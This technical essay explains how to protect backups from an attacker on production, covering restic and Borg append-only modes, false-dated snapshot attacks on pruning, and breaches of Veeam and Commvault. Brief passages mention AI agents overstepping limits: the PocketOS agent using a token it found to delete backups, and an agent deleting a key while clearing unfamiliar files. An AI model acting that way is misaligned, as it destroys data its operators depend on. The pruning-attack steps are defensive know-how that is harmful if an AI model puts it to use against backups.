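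Rules about free space are the most dangerous of the four, because they can override a retention period that looks safe. The manual for Back In Time, a Linux backup program, gives an example under *remove retention* that keeps one backup per month for six months but also requires 100 GiB of free space. With 80 GiB free, the program deletes the two oldest backups, leaving four months of history instead of six. An attacker on production could cause this by creating large files of random data and waiting for the backup server to copy them. It is safer to stop the run and raise an alarm when the disk is nearly full, although the company will have no new backups until somebody makes room.

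In the company's rsync arrangement, the backup server makes one snapshot a night by its own clock. Thirty new copies take 30 nights, so new copies can't quickly push out the old ones, even under the rule that counts copies. A backup server that only fetches snapshots made elsewhere lacks this protection. In a zrepl pull, the backup server schedules the pull, but production takes the snapshots and controls how many there are. If the backup server keeps only the latest ten, an administrator on production can take ten within a minute, and the backup server will prune all the older ones after the next pull.

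zrepl's "grid" rule, which the sample configuration uses, resists this better. It divides the past into intervals, such as 35 single days, and keeps a set number of the oldest snapshots in each. Ten snapshots from the same minute compete with each other for one place and leave last week's alone. The grid also measures age from the newest snapshot, not from today's date, so nothing expires merely because production has stopped sending. It does rely on the creation dates of snapshots that production made, which leaves an opening for falsely dated ones.

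### Alarms for failed and poisoned backups

A blocked backup is the easiest attack to detect, as long as a system outside production checks for it. The backup server can raise an alarm whenever its newest copy is more than, say, 26 hours old. One fork of zrepl has commands that check the age of the newest and oldest snapshots and can run from a daily script. Google recommends alerts that go off whenever a recovery process doesn't report success, even if it reports no error. NCSC says that stopped backups should trigger an alert, and that the alert should get through even if the customer's own systems are compromised. The company might use a text message for this, since an attacker on production could intercept an email sent through production's mail server.

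A sudden change in size can reveal crude poisoning. An empty export shrinks the night's copy to almost nothing. Encrypting the whole database changes nearly all of it, so a transfer that normally contains one day's orders may grow to the size of the full database. If the company uses rsync to mirror deletions, it can set `--max-delete` a little above the normal number and treat exit code 25 as an alarm. In these cases the backup server should also suspend pruning until somebody has looked, so that older copies aren't deleted before anyone reads the alert.

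Slow damage can stay below any such threshold. Google contrasts a drop from a million rows to ten within a minute with a loss of ten rows a minute over several weeks. The slower loss adds up to 14,400 rows a day, which might be hard to tell from ordinary activity in a large database. RansomWeb would probably have passed a size check too, because the attackers encrypted only some fields and did so gradually.

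To detect that kind of damage, the company has to restore a copy and inspect its contents. Google's engineers recommend automating complete test restores and running them continuously, partly because a backup can turn out to be empty. Grigorev's nightly test at DataTalks.Club, which loads the latest backup and runs a simple query, would catch an empty or unreadable copy but might miss RansomWeb, since a query that counts rows still works when the fields are encrypted. A better test for the company would read some customer names and addresses and compare a few old orders with values stored on the backup server.

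The test also has to run on a separate machine with no connection to production. If the company checked a restored database through its normal website, a RansomWeb-style modification would fetch the key and decrypt the fields, and the test would pass. The separate machine would show the encrypted text. Source-side encryption makes this harder because the backup server cannot read the copies it stores, so the company needs another trusted machine that holds the backup key.

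Hidden files need a further check, because a test that examines only the files it finds will pass even if the orders are missing. The backup server can compare each night's copy with its own list of expected databases and directories, and production administrators should not be able to edit that list. Google Drive does something similar with live data by regularly checking that stored files match the listings in users' folders.

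With a nightly test, the company would detect any damage the test covers within about a day, and 30 daily copies would then leave about four weeks to react. Damage the test misses, such as small changes to the prices in old orders, could go undetected until a customer or an accountant notices it.

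## Can production push its backups without being able to delete them?

Production can do this if the store rejects its deletion requests. The company's nightly job would still log in from the database server and upload the orders, but an engineer or agent who took its credential could only add to the store. A pruning job still has to delete old copies before the disk fills up, and it usually relies on dates and counts that production supplied. By falsifying them, an attacker may be able to cause the pruning job to delete a copy.

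### restic's append-only server

restic is an open-source backup program that encrypts data on the client and uploads it to a store called a repository. It splits files into pieces and uploads each distinct piece once, so many snapshots can share a piece that production uploaded months ago. A small companion program, rest-server, can stand in front of the repository and control what clients do there.

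The `--append-only` option in rest-server lets a client read and write data but not delete or overwrite it, as restic's *Removing backup snapshots* explains. Few other storage types that restic supports have such a mode. For those without one, an administrator can apply the same restriction by putting rclone, a file-copying program, between the client and the storage.

Clients can still delete lock files, which keep two restic jobs from interfering with each other. In the forum thread *Locking + append-only mode*, a user asks what a hostile client could do by repeatedly removing the locks while a trusted machine prunes. Pruning deletes only data that no listed snapshot uses, so removing the locks is more likely to damage a snapshot that arrives during the run than an old one.

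Removing old snapshots in restic takes two commands. `forget` removes snapshots from the list according to a policy, and `prune` then deletes the data that only those snapshots used. Both need full access to the repository, including permission to delete. If the database server had that access, append-only mode would not protect the backups, so restic recommends running both commands from a separate, well-secured client. That client needs its own credential, and production's administrators should not be able to log in to it.

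The maintenance machine also needs the repository's password, because restic has to decrypt the snapshot list before it can apply a policy. If the company prunes on the backup server, that server can read every order it stores, even though the data was encrypted at the source. Pruning on a third machine avoids this but gives the company one more system to guard.

The protection also depends on rest-server enforcing it correctly. In an early version, a client could overwrite the repository's configuration file despite append-only mode. Another flaw let a client reach another user's files, and send a deletion request for them, by putting a slash in its username. Both flaws have been fixed.

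### How false dates defeat a pruning rule

Suppose the database server pushes a snapshot every Friday at 22:00. The maintenance machine keeps three weekly snapshots and prunes at 03:00 on Sundays. On Saturday 21 November 2026, an attacker takes over the database server. They can't delete the three real snapshots, but restic's `backup --time` option lets them put any date on a new one. The attacker uploads three empty snapshots, each dated one minute after a real one.

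| Week | Real snapshot | False snapshot, uploaded 21 November | After pruning on 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 November | 6 November, 22:00 | 6 November, 22:01 | Only the false one |
| 9–15 November | 13 November, 22:00 | 13 November, 22:01 | Only the false one |
| 16–22 November | 20 November, 22:00 | 20 November, 22:01 | Only the false one |

On Sunday, `forget` sorts the list from newest to oldest and keeps the first snapshot it finds in each week, as restic's source code shows. The false snapshots take all three places, so `forget` drops the real ones and `prune` deletes their data. If the machine had run only `forget`, the data would still be in the repository, but recovering it would be messy and would lose some metadata, according to restic.

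restic describes this attack in its own manual. Append-only mode works as designed throughout, because the server receives valid uploads from production and valid deletions from the maintenance machine. restic does apply its policy separately to each combination of host name and path, to prevent unrelated backups from displacing each other. That doesn't help here, since the attacker can empty the usual directory and back it up from the usual machine.

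In the forum thread *Snapshot time question (possible attack)*, one commenter calls such an attack unlikely because most ransomware is automated and would not detect that its victim uses restic. That may be true of mass-market ransomware, but a person or an AI agent with full control of the database server can read the backup script and look up the manual.

### What keep-within protects, and for how long

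restic's remedy is the `--keep-within` option. With `--keep-within 7d`, `forget` keeps every snapshot dated within seven days of the newest one, however many there are. A false snapshot can then sit beside a real one but can't displace it, and the administrator has time to notice the extra entries.

Keeping seven days would have saved only the real snapshot from 20 November. The protected period counts back from the newest snapshot, the false one from 20 November at 22:01, so it begins on 13 November at 22:01, a minute after that Friday's real snapshot. The weekly rule would remove that snapshot and the one from 6 November. With `--keep-within 21d`, all three real snapshots would survive.

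A longer period takes up more space. A machine that backs up every hour must keep 504 snapshots to cover 21 days. A user in *Security suggestion for append-only servers* describes a similar case, with hourly backups, a rule that keeps 30 daily snapshots, and `--keep-within 3d`. That option adds about 72 hourly snapshots, but an attacker can still get rid of every good snapshot more than three days old.

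The protection also expires. Suppose the company uses `--keep-within 7d`, and after the break-in the database server sends a worthless snapshot every night with its true date. The last good snapshot is from 20 November at 22:00. If pruning runs just after the upload on 28 November, the protected period begins on 21 November, too late to include the last good snapshot. To keep that snapshot, the company must notice the attack and suspend pruning before that run, just as it would with a pull backup that has a seven-day retention period.

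`--keep-within` counts the seven days back from the newest snapshot, not from the day `forget` runs. If the attacker only blocks new backups, the last good snapshot remains the newest and is kept indefinitely. It can be lost on day eight only if the store holds a newer snapshot. The attacker can easily add one, or the nightly job can do so by backing up files the attacker has encrypted.

Some options with similar names do not give this protection. `--keep-within-daily 7d` keeps only the latest snapshot from each of the last seven days, so a false snapshot dated later the same day still displaces the real one.

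restic once handled dates in the future badly too. In *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?*, a user worried that an attacker could add a snapshot dated 2300 and make all the real ones look centuries old. A reply explains that this would have worked before version 0.12.1. Since then, `--keep-within` has ignored future dates when looking for the newest snapshot, a change recorded in restic's *forget*. It also keeps the future-dated snapshots themselves.

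Rules that count snapshots still treat snapshots with future dates as the newest. An attacker could fill all three places in the company's weekly rule with snapshots dated in three different weeks of 2027, without knowing when the real ones were made. Adding `--keep-within` protects the recent snapshots from this as well. "Future" here means later than the clock of the machine that runs `forget`, so an attacker who could set that clock forward would bring the old problem back.

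### Should the server check the dates?

In 2025, the user who worked through the hourly case proposed a simpler defence in the same thread. With an option such as `--max-backdate 1h`, the server would accept only snapshots dated within an hour of the current time. An administrator could temporarily switch off the limit to import old backups, or widen it to allow for slow uploads and inaccurate clocks. The server would have rejected all three false snapshots uploaded on 21 November.

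Someone replying in the thread explained why rest-server can't do it. Clients encrypt each snapshot's date along with the rest of its contents, and the server has no key, so it can't check the date. restic would need a trusted source of timestamps. The storage's record of when each file arrived might work, but the person replying had no time to pursue the idea.

An earlier thread, *Append-only mode*, contains much the same request and the same answer, with a warning that using file times would require changes to restic, rest-server and perhaps the protocol between them. The proposal has not led to a release. In June 2026, restic (2026) listed no such check among the changes in version 0.19.0, and the July announcement of version 0.19.1 mentions only minor bug fixes (restic, 2026).

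The maintenance machine can make the check itself because it has the password. A reply in *Snapshot time question (possible attack)* recommends exporting the snapshot list to a database and comparing it with the current list before each `forget`. If the company recorded the list every night, it could stop pruning whenever a new snapshot was dated earlier than the previous night's list. A slow backup might occasionally set off a false alarm. Other advice in the thread is to prune rarely, never automatically, and only after verifying the backups, which takes more disk space and somebody's time.

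### Borg's append-only mode

Version 1 of BorgBackup (Borg) handles deletion differently. Its repository is a log, and every command that writes to it appends a transaction. When a client deletes a snapshot, Borg appends a transaction that marks the data as deleted. A later step called compaction rewrites the files and frees the space.

Append-only mode in BorgBackup version 1 prevents compaction but not deletion. The version 1.4 documentation page *borg serve* warns that a client can still run `delete` and `prune`. An attacker on the database server could therefore remove every snapshot from the list, although the data would stay on the backup server's disk.

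An administrator can undo this by hand. In an example from BorgBackup's *Additional Notes*, an attacker gets in at 15:54:00. In the log, transaction 5 finished at 15:53:52 and transaction 11 at 15:54:23. Each transaction takes its number from the last file it wrote, so transaction 11 covers files 6 to 11. The administrator copies the repository for safety, removes a few index files, and deletes data files 6 to 13, which hold everything written after the break-in. This returns the repository to its state at transaction 5.

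This works only if nobody has compacted the repository. According to BorgBackup's notes, once a trusted machine writes to the repository in normal mode, Borg permanently removes whatever the client had marked as deleted, and a scheduled `borg prune` can make append-only mode pointless. Since version 1.2, compaction has been a separate command, `borg compact`, which normally leaves a little more time to recover the data. But a weekly maintenance job that runs `prune` and then `compact` will make the attacker's deletions permanent along with its own.

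BorgBackup recommends running `borg check --verify-data` before compaction, because an attacker might delete a few pieces of a snapshot and leave it looking intact. If the attacker deleted a whole snapshot, this check may find nothing corrupt, so the administrator should also compare the list of snapshots with an earlier one.

Borg's developers disagreed about whether append-only mode was worth having. Beermann (2018), in *questions about append-only mode repository*, called it a "misfeature" that the project had added because everyone thought a proper solution was months away. Waldmann (2018), replying there, saw two safe ways to use it. An administrator could leave it on forever and accept a growing repository, or make sure the remaining backups were sufficient before deleting anything. He admitted Borg offered little help with the second, but he knew of nothing better.

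The usual arrangement uses two SSH keys. The backup server restricts the database server's key to running `borg serve --append-only` and the maintenance machine's key to running `borg serve` without that option. The database server must have no other access to the backup server, since someone with an ordinary login there could delete the repository's files with `rm`.

### Borg 2's permissions

Version 2 stores each object separately instead of adding to a log, and it replaces append-only mode with permissions. The version 2 edition of BorgBackup's *borg serve* lists four settings:

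- `all`, the default, allows everything.
- `no-delete` allows reading and writing but forbids deleting or overwriting.
- `write-only` allows new snapshots but forbids reading, deleting or overwriting existing ones.
- `read-only` allows only reading.

BorgBackup's release notes, *Important notes 2.x*, date the change to 2025. A test version on 6 May removed the last of the append-only code, one on 23 May added the permissions, and one on 19 June made them available through `borg serve --permissions`. Some users heard only about the removal, and a discussion titled *BorgBackup 2 has no server-side append-only anymore* opens with advice for people who want to move to restic. But the `no-delete` permission is stricter than the old mode, because the server rejects the deletion instead of recording it for a later clean-up.

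The default is `all`, so an administrator who omits the option lets production delete backups. Even with `no-delete`, Borg also lets a client choose a snapshot's timestamp, so an attack with false dates might work against its pruning rules too. Version 2 has a tag that exempts a snapshot from deletion and pruning. Each month, after a successful test restore, the company's maintenance machine could attach this tag to one snapshot.

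Even a trusted machine's deletions are easier to reverse in Borg 2. According to BorgBackup's *Borg 2.0 (preliminary information)*, `delete` and `prune` only hide snapshots, and `borg undelete` can restore them until somebody runs `borg compact`.

Version 2 is not ready for a company's only backup. BorgBackup's *Release 2.0.0b22* (2026), a test version from July, carries a warning against using it on production repositories. Borg users at that point still had to use the older mode, with its clean-up problem.

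### Object storage and Tarsnap

Many companies push their backups to object storage, a cloud service such as Amazon S3 that stores each file as an object. The customer can issue a key that can upload objects but not delete them. An upload-only key is not always enough to protect the backups, because uploading an object under an existing name can replace the old one.

Versioning closes that gap because the service keeps the earlier version when a client overwrites an object, and an ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the object. To remove the data permanently, a client has to specify which version to delete. A reply in *restic backup needs to be able to create new objects in S3* describes this behaviour and adds that restic cannot specify versions. But an attacker isn't limited to restic, so the company must not give production's key permission to delete versions.

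Hidden versions still take up space, so customers usually set a rule that deletes them after a certain time. This recreates the weakness of Borg's old mode. If production's key can hide objects, an attacker can use it to hide the whole backup. Under a 30-day rule, the company then has 30 days to notice before the service deletes it.

A retention lock is stronger because not even the maintenance machine can delete a locked version before the lock expires. In the November example, the false snapshots would still have caused `forget` to select the wrong snapshots for deletion, but the storage would have rejected the deletions. The lock must be one that no administrator can lift, because an attacker with administrator access could remove it, as Storm-0501 did with several of its victim's protections.

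Locks are awkward for programs that share data between snapshots. Suppose each object is locked for 30 days from the day it is uploaded. Tonight's snapshot may depend on a piece from March whose lock expired in April, so an attacker who can delete objects could ruin the snapshot by removing that piece. The backup program has to extend the lock on every object that a protected snapshot still uses. One commenter in *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?* suggests locking snapshots this way but notes that restic would need proper support for it. Developers of other tools are working on similar ideas. For example, Ebner (2026) proposes changes to Proxmox Backup Server in *pbs-api-types*.

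Tarsnap, a paid online backup service, lets an administrator leave a write-only key on the database server and keep the full key elsewhere for restores and pruning. hiAndrewQuinn, who uses both Tarsnap and restic, notes that a thief with the write-only key can't delete anything but can keep uploading junk to drain the account's balance. If a service deletes the data of customers who stop paying, draining the account can eventually get the backups deleted too, so the company should have balance warnings sent somewhere production's administrators can't intercept them.

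### What an attacker can still do

An attacker who can only add data can still fill the store, though size limits help contain this. restic's *Rest Server* describes a `--max-size` option for rest-server, and BorgBackup version 1 offers a storage quota. A limit stops one compromised client from using up the space that other machines need, but that client's own backups will fail once it reaches the limit.

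A full disk also makes cleaning up harder. restic's `prune` normally needs some free space, so the administrator may have to run it in a mode that does not rewrite partly used files. That mode frees space only if `forget` has already removed some snapshots. An administrator in a hurry might remove the oldest snapshots, which may be the only good ones. It is safer to list the recent snapshots and remove the junk ones first.

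Size limits don't stop an attacker with a push credential from uploading many tiny snapshots in an evening. Administrators who use push should therefore avoid retention rules that keep a fixed number of copies, or combine them with a period during which nothing expires.

Append-only access does not necessarily prevent reading. restic's append-only mode and Borg's `no-delete` setting both let the client read existing backups, and the database server holds the password, so an intruder could download the company's whole backup history. Borg's `write-only` setting and Tarsnap's write-only keys are meant to prevent this. A separate repository for each machine at least limits an intruder to that machine's history. In the discussion of Borg's change, the user homebrewer describes such a setup for restic, with a different username and password for every server.

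Careless handling of the maintenance credential can undo all these restrictions. For example, the engineer might run `forget` from the database server to free up space and leave the unrestricted key in a script there. The PocketOS agent found its token in a similarly unrelated file. Temporarily switching off restrictions is also risky. BorgBackup advises administrators to block all remote access while a repository is in normal mode for pruning, because the database server's nightly job, or an intruder using its key, could otherwise connect with full rights.

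### When restricted push equals pull

The arrangements differ in what happens to a deletion request from production and in who can later remove the data for good.

| Production's access | Can it read old copies? | Effect of its deletion request | Who can remove the data for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| restic, append-only server | Yes | Refused | The maintenance machine |
| Borg 1, append-only mode | Yes | Snapshot marked as deleted | Whoever compacts in normal mode |
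| Borg 2, `no-delete` | Yes | Refused | A client with full permissions |
| Borg 2, `write-only` | No | Refused | A client with full permissions |
| Versioned bucket, key may hide objects | If the key allows it | Object hidden | The clean-up rule, or a key that can delete versions |
| Tarsnap, write-only key | No | Refused | The holder of a key that can delete |

Restricted push protects existing copies from production just as well as pull does if three conditions hold: the store enforces the restriction, production has no other credential or login that could lift it, and the pruning job does not let production decide which copies look old or superfluous. Many setups meet the first two conditions but fail the third, as the company's did in November.

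Pull can also fail the third condition. This may happen with zrepl, because production makes the snapshots that the backup server prunes. The rsync arrangement avoids this because the backup server takes and dates its own snapshots.

A company that has to push can give the backup server the same control over dates. The server can take a nightly file-system snapshot of the disk that holds the repository, which BorgBackup's documentation mentions as an addition to append-only mode. It dates these snapshots by its own clock and deletes them after, say, 30 days. If false dates had made `forget` remove the wrong snapshots on 22 November, the administrator could have restored the repository as it stood after the evening upload on the 20th, with all three real snapshots in place. Data that `prune` deletes would keep using space for another 30 days. The maintenance machine must not have permission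 to delete the file-system snapshots, or anyone who took it over could delete both them and the backups.

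## What power over production does a pull backup system need?

In principle, a pull backup system only needs to read the data it copies, but many backup servers hold administrator logins for every machine they back up. An intruder on such a server can destroy both the production data and its backups.

### The case against pull

Suppose the company grows to forty servers, and every night its backup server logs in to each of them as root. An intruder on the backup server can read the keys from its disk and log in to all forty machines. The intruder can then delete the orders from production and the copies from the backup server. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost their backups through the same weakness, except that here the dangerous credentials are on the backup side.

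With push, each of the forty servers would hold a key that can only add copies to its own repository. An intruder on the backup server would find no production logins. They could delete the copies and read any that production had not encrypted, but the forty servers would keep running and the company could start new backups elsewhere. Klara recommends push so that nobody can use a compromised backup server to get into every other machine.

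Data theft using a pull server's keys may look like a normal backup, because the server already logs in to every machine at night and transfers large amounts of data. Firewalls also have to let the server reach every machine, including those that administrators otherwise keep apart.

BorgBackup's warning about unlimited damage applies to its simplest pull method. The backup server uses SSHFS, a program that makes a remote machine's files appear on a local disk, and runs Borg on those files. Reading the whole system this way requires a root login on production, so the manual advises using pull mode only from a server the administrator fully trusts.

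Both warnings are about privileged access. A backup server that can read one directory of exported orders is a much smaller threat than one with forty root logins. But even read access can be dangerous if it covers a whole machine.

### What a thief can do with read access

A copy of a whole server includes its password file, which stores each password as a hash, a scrambled form that a thief can test guesses against for as long as they like. It also includes private SSH keys, database passwords in configuration files, and API tokens. Many of these credentials let whoever holds them make changes as well as read data. For example, anyone who could read a backup of the file that held PocketOS's token could have sent Railway the same deletion request.

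Intruders already use backup functions to collect credentials. In one break-in described by The DFIR Report, they ran `wbadmin`, a Windows backup program, to extract the database of Active Directory, the Windows service that manages an organisation's accounts. The database holds the password hashes for those accounts. Windows normally keeps the file locked, but a snapshot contains a readable copy. *The Curious Case of an Egg-Cellent Resume* (The DFIR Report, 2024) describes another case, in which intruders created Windows snapshots, probably to get at credentials.

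An administrator can exclude password files from the backup job, but if the exclusion list is on the backup server, an intruder there can ignore it. The restriction has to be set on production, in the permissions of the account that the backup server uses.

### Why many products need more than reading

The files on a Linux server belong to many different users, and an ordinary account cannot read all of them. An administrator who wants a complete copy usually runs the backup as root, even though root can also change everything.

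A pull backup system may also need permission to manage snapshots, because data can change during the copy. If the job reads a database's files over twenty minutes, the first file may not match the last, so many tools take a snapshot and copy from that. Klara describes how syncoid, a ZFS copying tool, creates a snapshot on the source, sends it, and keeps it as the starting point for the next run. After the next run, syncoid destroys the old snapshot on both machines. A backup server that pulls with syncoid therefore needs permission to create and destroy snapshots on production. ZFS has traditionally used a single "destroy" permission for snapshots and live file systems, so a login that can destroy old snapshots may also be able to destroy live data.

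The TrueNAS design described earlier avoids this by giving the backup account only the "send" and "hold" permissions. With zrepl, the backup server doesn't need a general login either, because zrepl's own program on production carries out its requests. However, those requests still include pruning production's snapshots.

Virtual machines increase the risk. A company may run dozens of them on one physical host, under a control program called a hypervisor. A backup product can copy all their disks through the hypervisor without logging in to any of them, but it needs a powerful hypervisor account to do so. *Security Considerations*, an older manual page from the backup software vendor Veeam, warns that the backup server passes the hypervisor's credentials to helper machines called proxies during a backup, and that an administrator on a proxy can intercept them.

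Veeam's server also stores the passwords for the other systems it connects to. It encrypts them, but according to the manual, an administrator on the backup server can decrypt them. This is hard to avoid, because a server that has to log in unattended must be able to recover the passwords by itself. The encryption protects the passwords if someone steals a copy of the database, but does little to protect them from someone who controls the server.

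Other products install a program on each production machine, often with administrator rights, and control that program from the backup server. Restoring data also requires write access, and many companies leave that permission in place all year even though they need it on only a few days.

### Break-ins at backup systems

In 2025, intruders used a backup company's stored credentials to reach its customers' live systems. Commvault runs a cloud service called Metallic that backs up customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which hold their email and documents. To read that data, the service logs in with an application secret, a password for a program. On 20 February, Microsoft told Commvault about unauthorised activity in the part of Azure where it ran the service. Commvault's *Notice* (2025), dated 4 May, attributes the activity to a nation-state group and says the group may have obtained some of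 the secrets. The US cybersecurity agency CISA goes further in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025), which states that the secrets gave the intruders access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments.

Commvault said in its first notice, on 7 March, that "a handful" of customers were affected, and it has maintained that nobody gained unauthorised access to the backup data it stores. If that is true, the copies stayed intact while the live data was exposed, the reverse of the PocketOS loss. Commvault has an interest in describing the damage as small, but its account of the backups doesn't conflict with CISA's account of the live systems.

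CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of High-Severity Vulnerability in Commvault Software* (2025) describes the flaw involved, which let an attacker who already had a login install web shells, small programs that run commands sent through a web server. CISA suspected a wider campaign against cloud services that had default settings and excessive permissions.

Companies that run their own backup servers face similar attacks. Nexo Causal's *Duas falhas críticas do Veeam Service Provider Console, corrigidas em agosto* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a news report, says that CISA has recorded four flaws in Veeam's main product that ransomware attackers have used since December 2022. The intruders in the 2024 DFIR Report case exploited a Veeam flaw from 2023 to attack a backup server. The intruders in the Active Directory case also extracted and decrypted the credentials stored in Veeam, which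 its manual had warned an administrator could do.

In October 2026, attackers combined two flaws in backup servers from Ahsay, a smaller vendor, to get past the login and run commands, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit AhsayCBS Flaws to Deploy Sandbox-Evading Python Backdoor* (2026). Ahsay had not yet released a fix. The security firm Huntress found that one intruder had installed five kinds of web shell, two cryptocurrency miners, and a backdoor built to run only on the machine where the intruder had placed it. The intruder then looked for logins to the rest of the network on a Veeam server in the same environment, where Huntress saw a script that read and decrypted the credentials stored in Veeam's database.

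The Veeam Service Provider Console, which companies use to manage backups for many customers, is another case. On 4 August 2026, Veeam (2026) announced fixes for two critical flaws. One let an attacker with no login impersonate a backup agent, the program on a customer's machine, and obtain that agent's credentials. The other let an attacker with limited rights write files on the management server and possibly run code there. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Veeam security advisory (AV26-777)* (2026) urged administrators to update. The Centre has since warned that attackers are exploiting both flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit 10 Veeam and OpenEMR Vulnerabilities in Active Cyberattacks* (2026), and an EU catalogue of exploited flaws has listed them since 23 November. Nobody has published how the attacks work or whether they have succeeded.

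Some flaws let a production user into the backup server first. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 Veeam fixed one that let anyone with an account in an organization's Windows domain run code on its backup server. An engineer's ordinary account, or one issued to an AI agent, could have been enough. NCSC Ireland (2026) rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but did not list it as exploited at the time. It did not affect version 13 of Veeam's software, but CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Veeam* (2026), a French government notice from 26 November, reports flaws in version 13.1 of Veeam's ready-made backup servers that let a remote attacker run code.

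Push servers run software with flaws too. Hammond and Stewart (2022), in *Critical Vulnerability Disclosure*, showed how an attacker could exploit a backup manager called R1Soft. An update in February 2023 reports that attackers had used the flaw to put backdoors on hundreds of servers. Push can leave an intruder on the backup server without any production logins to steal, though it doesn't make the break-in less likely. Pull can come close to the same protection if the stolen login allows very little.

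### Reducing what the login can do

The company's backup server already uses an SSH key that production restricts to one read-only command and one directory. An intruder who steals that key can read the exported orders but cannot open the password file, delete anything or run their own programs. If keys like this replaced all forty root logins, an intruder who stole them all could only read the forty permitted directories.

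Production should prepare the contents of each directory. The database server exports the orders and leaves out its own passwords and keys. Because the export is complete before the backup server connects, the backup server needs neither access to the live database nor snapshot rights. However, the company can no longer restore a whole machine in one step. It has to rebuild the operating system and settings from another source, then load the orders.

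Each production machine should also have its own key. If one key leaks, perhaps through an old disk from the backup server, the thief can reach only one machine, and the administrator can replace that key without interrupting the other 39 backups. Separate keys don't help against an intruder who controls the backup server, because it holds all 40 keys.

Such keys are normally standing credentials, which stay valid all the time. BorgBackup's documentation mentions a stricter arrangement with a new key for every pull, but another system would then have to issue the keys, and that system would need protection too. A simpler measure is a firewall rule on production that accepts the backup server's connections only between, say, 2 and 4 a.m. An intruder could wait for that window, but a login attempt at any other time would fail and could raise an alarm.

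After the Commvault intrusion, CISA applied the same ideas to cloud accounts. It advised customers to look for applications with more privileges than they need and, where they can, to change the secrets at least every 30 days. Some customers can also configure Microsoft 365 to accept the backup application's login only from Commvault's network addresses, although Microsoft charges extra. That would stop a thief from using a stolen secret on another network, but not from sending requests through Commvault's servers.

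Even with all these limits, the backup server can still read the orders. The company could prevent that by adding source-side encryption to the existing export. Production would encrypt each export with a public key, and somebody would keep the matching private key offline. The backup server would still fetch and prune the files but couldn't read them. Production couldn't read its old exports either, so an intruder there couldn't recover years of deleted customer records from them.

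Encrypted exports take more space, because the encrypted file changes completely every night even if only a few orders have changed. For a 20 GB export, thirty nightly copies would take 600 GB, whereas snapshots of the unencrypted file might need little more than 20 GB plus a month's changes. Backup programs that split the data into pieces before encrypting them avoid most of this extra storage, but they have to run on production.

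### Borg's reversed connections

Borg normally encrypts data on the machine where it runs. With SSHFS, Borg runs on the backup server, which therefore sees all the files unencrypted. BorgBackup's documentation describes two other methods in which the backup server opens the connection but Borg runs on production.

The first uses socat, a program that joins two data channels:

1. On the backup server, socat waits at a socket, a special file through which programs exchange data. When a program connects, socat starts `borg serve`, the part of Borg that receives backups, and limits it to one repository.
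2. The backup server logs in to production over SSH and creates a matching socket there. Anything that production writes to its socket travels back through the SSH connection to the backup server.
3. Borg on production reads the files, encrypts them and sends them through the socket.

Production doesn't hold a key for the backup server and can reach the repository only while the connection is open. During that time, it can run any Borg command the receiving side allows. The example starts `borg serve` in append-only mode, which the manual calls optional but a sensible default. Without that mode, an intruder on production can wait for the nightly connection and permanently delete the old copies.

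The second method uses an SSH agent, a program that keeps a private key in memory and uses it to answer login challenges. The backup server loads a key into the agent, logs in to production and gives production access to the agent (agent forwarding). Borg on production then opens a second connection back to the backup server. When the backup server sends a login challenge, production passes it to the forwarded agent, which answers it without the private key leaving the backup server.

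An intruder with full control of production can use every key in that agent while the connection is open. BorgBackup therefore recommends explicitly loading a separate key for each client that gives no access anywhere else. The backup server accepts the key only for an append-only session with one repository. Unlike the socat method, this method also requires the backup server to accept incoming connections from production.

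In the manual's example for the second method, the backup server can decrypt the copies. Borg stores the encryption key in the repository, protected by a passphrase, and the backup server sends that passphrase to production at the start of the run. The backup server also accepts production's identity automatically on first contact, so an impostor at that address could receive the passphrase. If the company doesn't trust its backup server with the data, it should store the passphrase on production and check production's identity before the first run.

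Even then, an intruder on the backup server might not need to decrypt anything. In both methods the backup server logs in to an account on production, and in the manual's setup that account can read the files to be backed up, so the intruder could use it to copy the originals. Production should therefore restrict that login to a fixed backup script that the backup server can start but not change.

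The socat method allows an even narrower login. The backup server could open only the tunnel while production's own scheduler ran Borg under a different account, so the backup server's account would need no access to the orders. The administrator should also turn off other kinds of forwarding for the backup server's account, since an intruder could use them to reach more machines on production's network.

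### ZFS raw sends

ZFS can copy an encrypted file system in two ways, which zrepl's documentation calls plain and raw sends. In a plain send, ZFS decrypts the data on production and sends it unencrypted, and the receiver can encrypt it again. In a raw send, which an administrator selects with the `-w` option, ZFS sends the encrypted blocks as they are on disk. Klara points out that the backup server then needs no access to the key.

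The backup server can still receive each night's changes, keep snapshots and prune old ones. It can also see some information that ZFS doesn't encrypt, such as the names of file systems and snapshots, but it cannot read a customer's order.

Production has to enforce raw mode. The live database needs its files decrypted, so production keeps the key loaded while the database runs. If the backup server can choose the options for the send command, an intruder there can leave out `-w` and receive the data unencrypted. The company can prevent this by restricting the backup server's SSH key to a script that always includes `-w`.

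The table compares what an intruder could do with each login, assuming that the administrator has applied the restrictions described above.

| Pull method | What the login allows on production | Can the backup server read the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Borg over SSHFS, as root | Anything | Yes |
| rsync, plain export | Reading one directory | Yes |
| rsync, export encrypted with a public key | Reading one directory | No |
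| Borg through a socat tunnel | Opening the tunnel | No |
| Borg with a forwarded SSH agent | Starting one backup script | No, if only production has the passphrase |
| ZFS raw send through a fixed script | Requesting encrypted snapshots | No |

### Losing the only key

Encryption creates a new way to destroy a backup. Suppose the company pulls encrypted copies every night and keeps the only passphrase in a file on the database server. If an intruder, or an agent clearing out files it doesn't recognise, deletes that file along with the database, the backup server still has thirty intact copies, but nobody can read them. A retention lock would not help, because the passphrase can be deleted without sending any request to the backup server.

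This also happens by accident. In *Hardening Backups Against Ransomware*, Owens (2022) writes that many organisations he had worked with realised their backups might survive an attack that destroyed the passwords and encryption keys. In other cases, logging in to the backup system depended on Active Directory, which could only be restored from that same system. His clients found these problems during exercises, but he says many ransomware victims have run into them in real attacks.

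Owens recommends a "battle box", an offline collection of the keys, emergency logins and instructions needed for a recovery, held by a few key administrators. It might contain an encrypted USB drive with a PIN pad and a set of printed documents. A sealed printout of the passphrase in a safe would be a good start for the company. Anyone with access to both the safe and the backup copies can read every order, so the safe should be somewhere neither server's administrator can enter alone.

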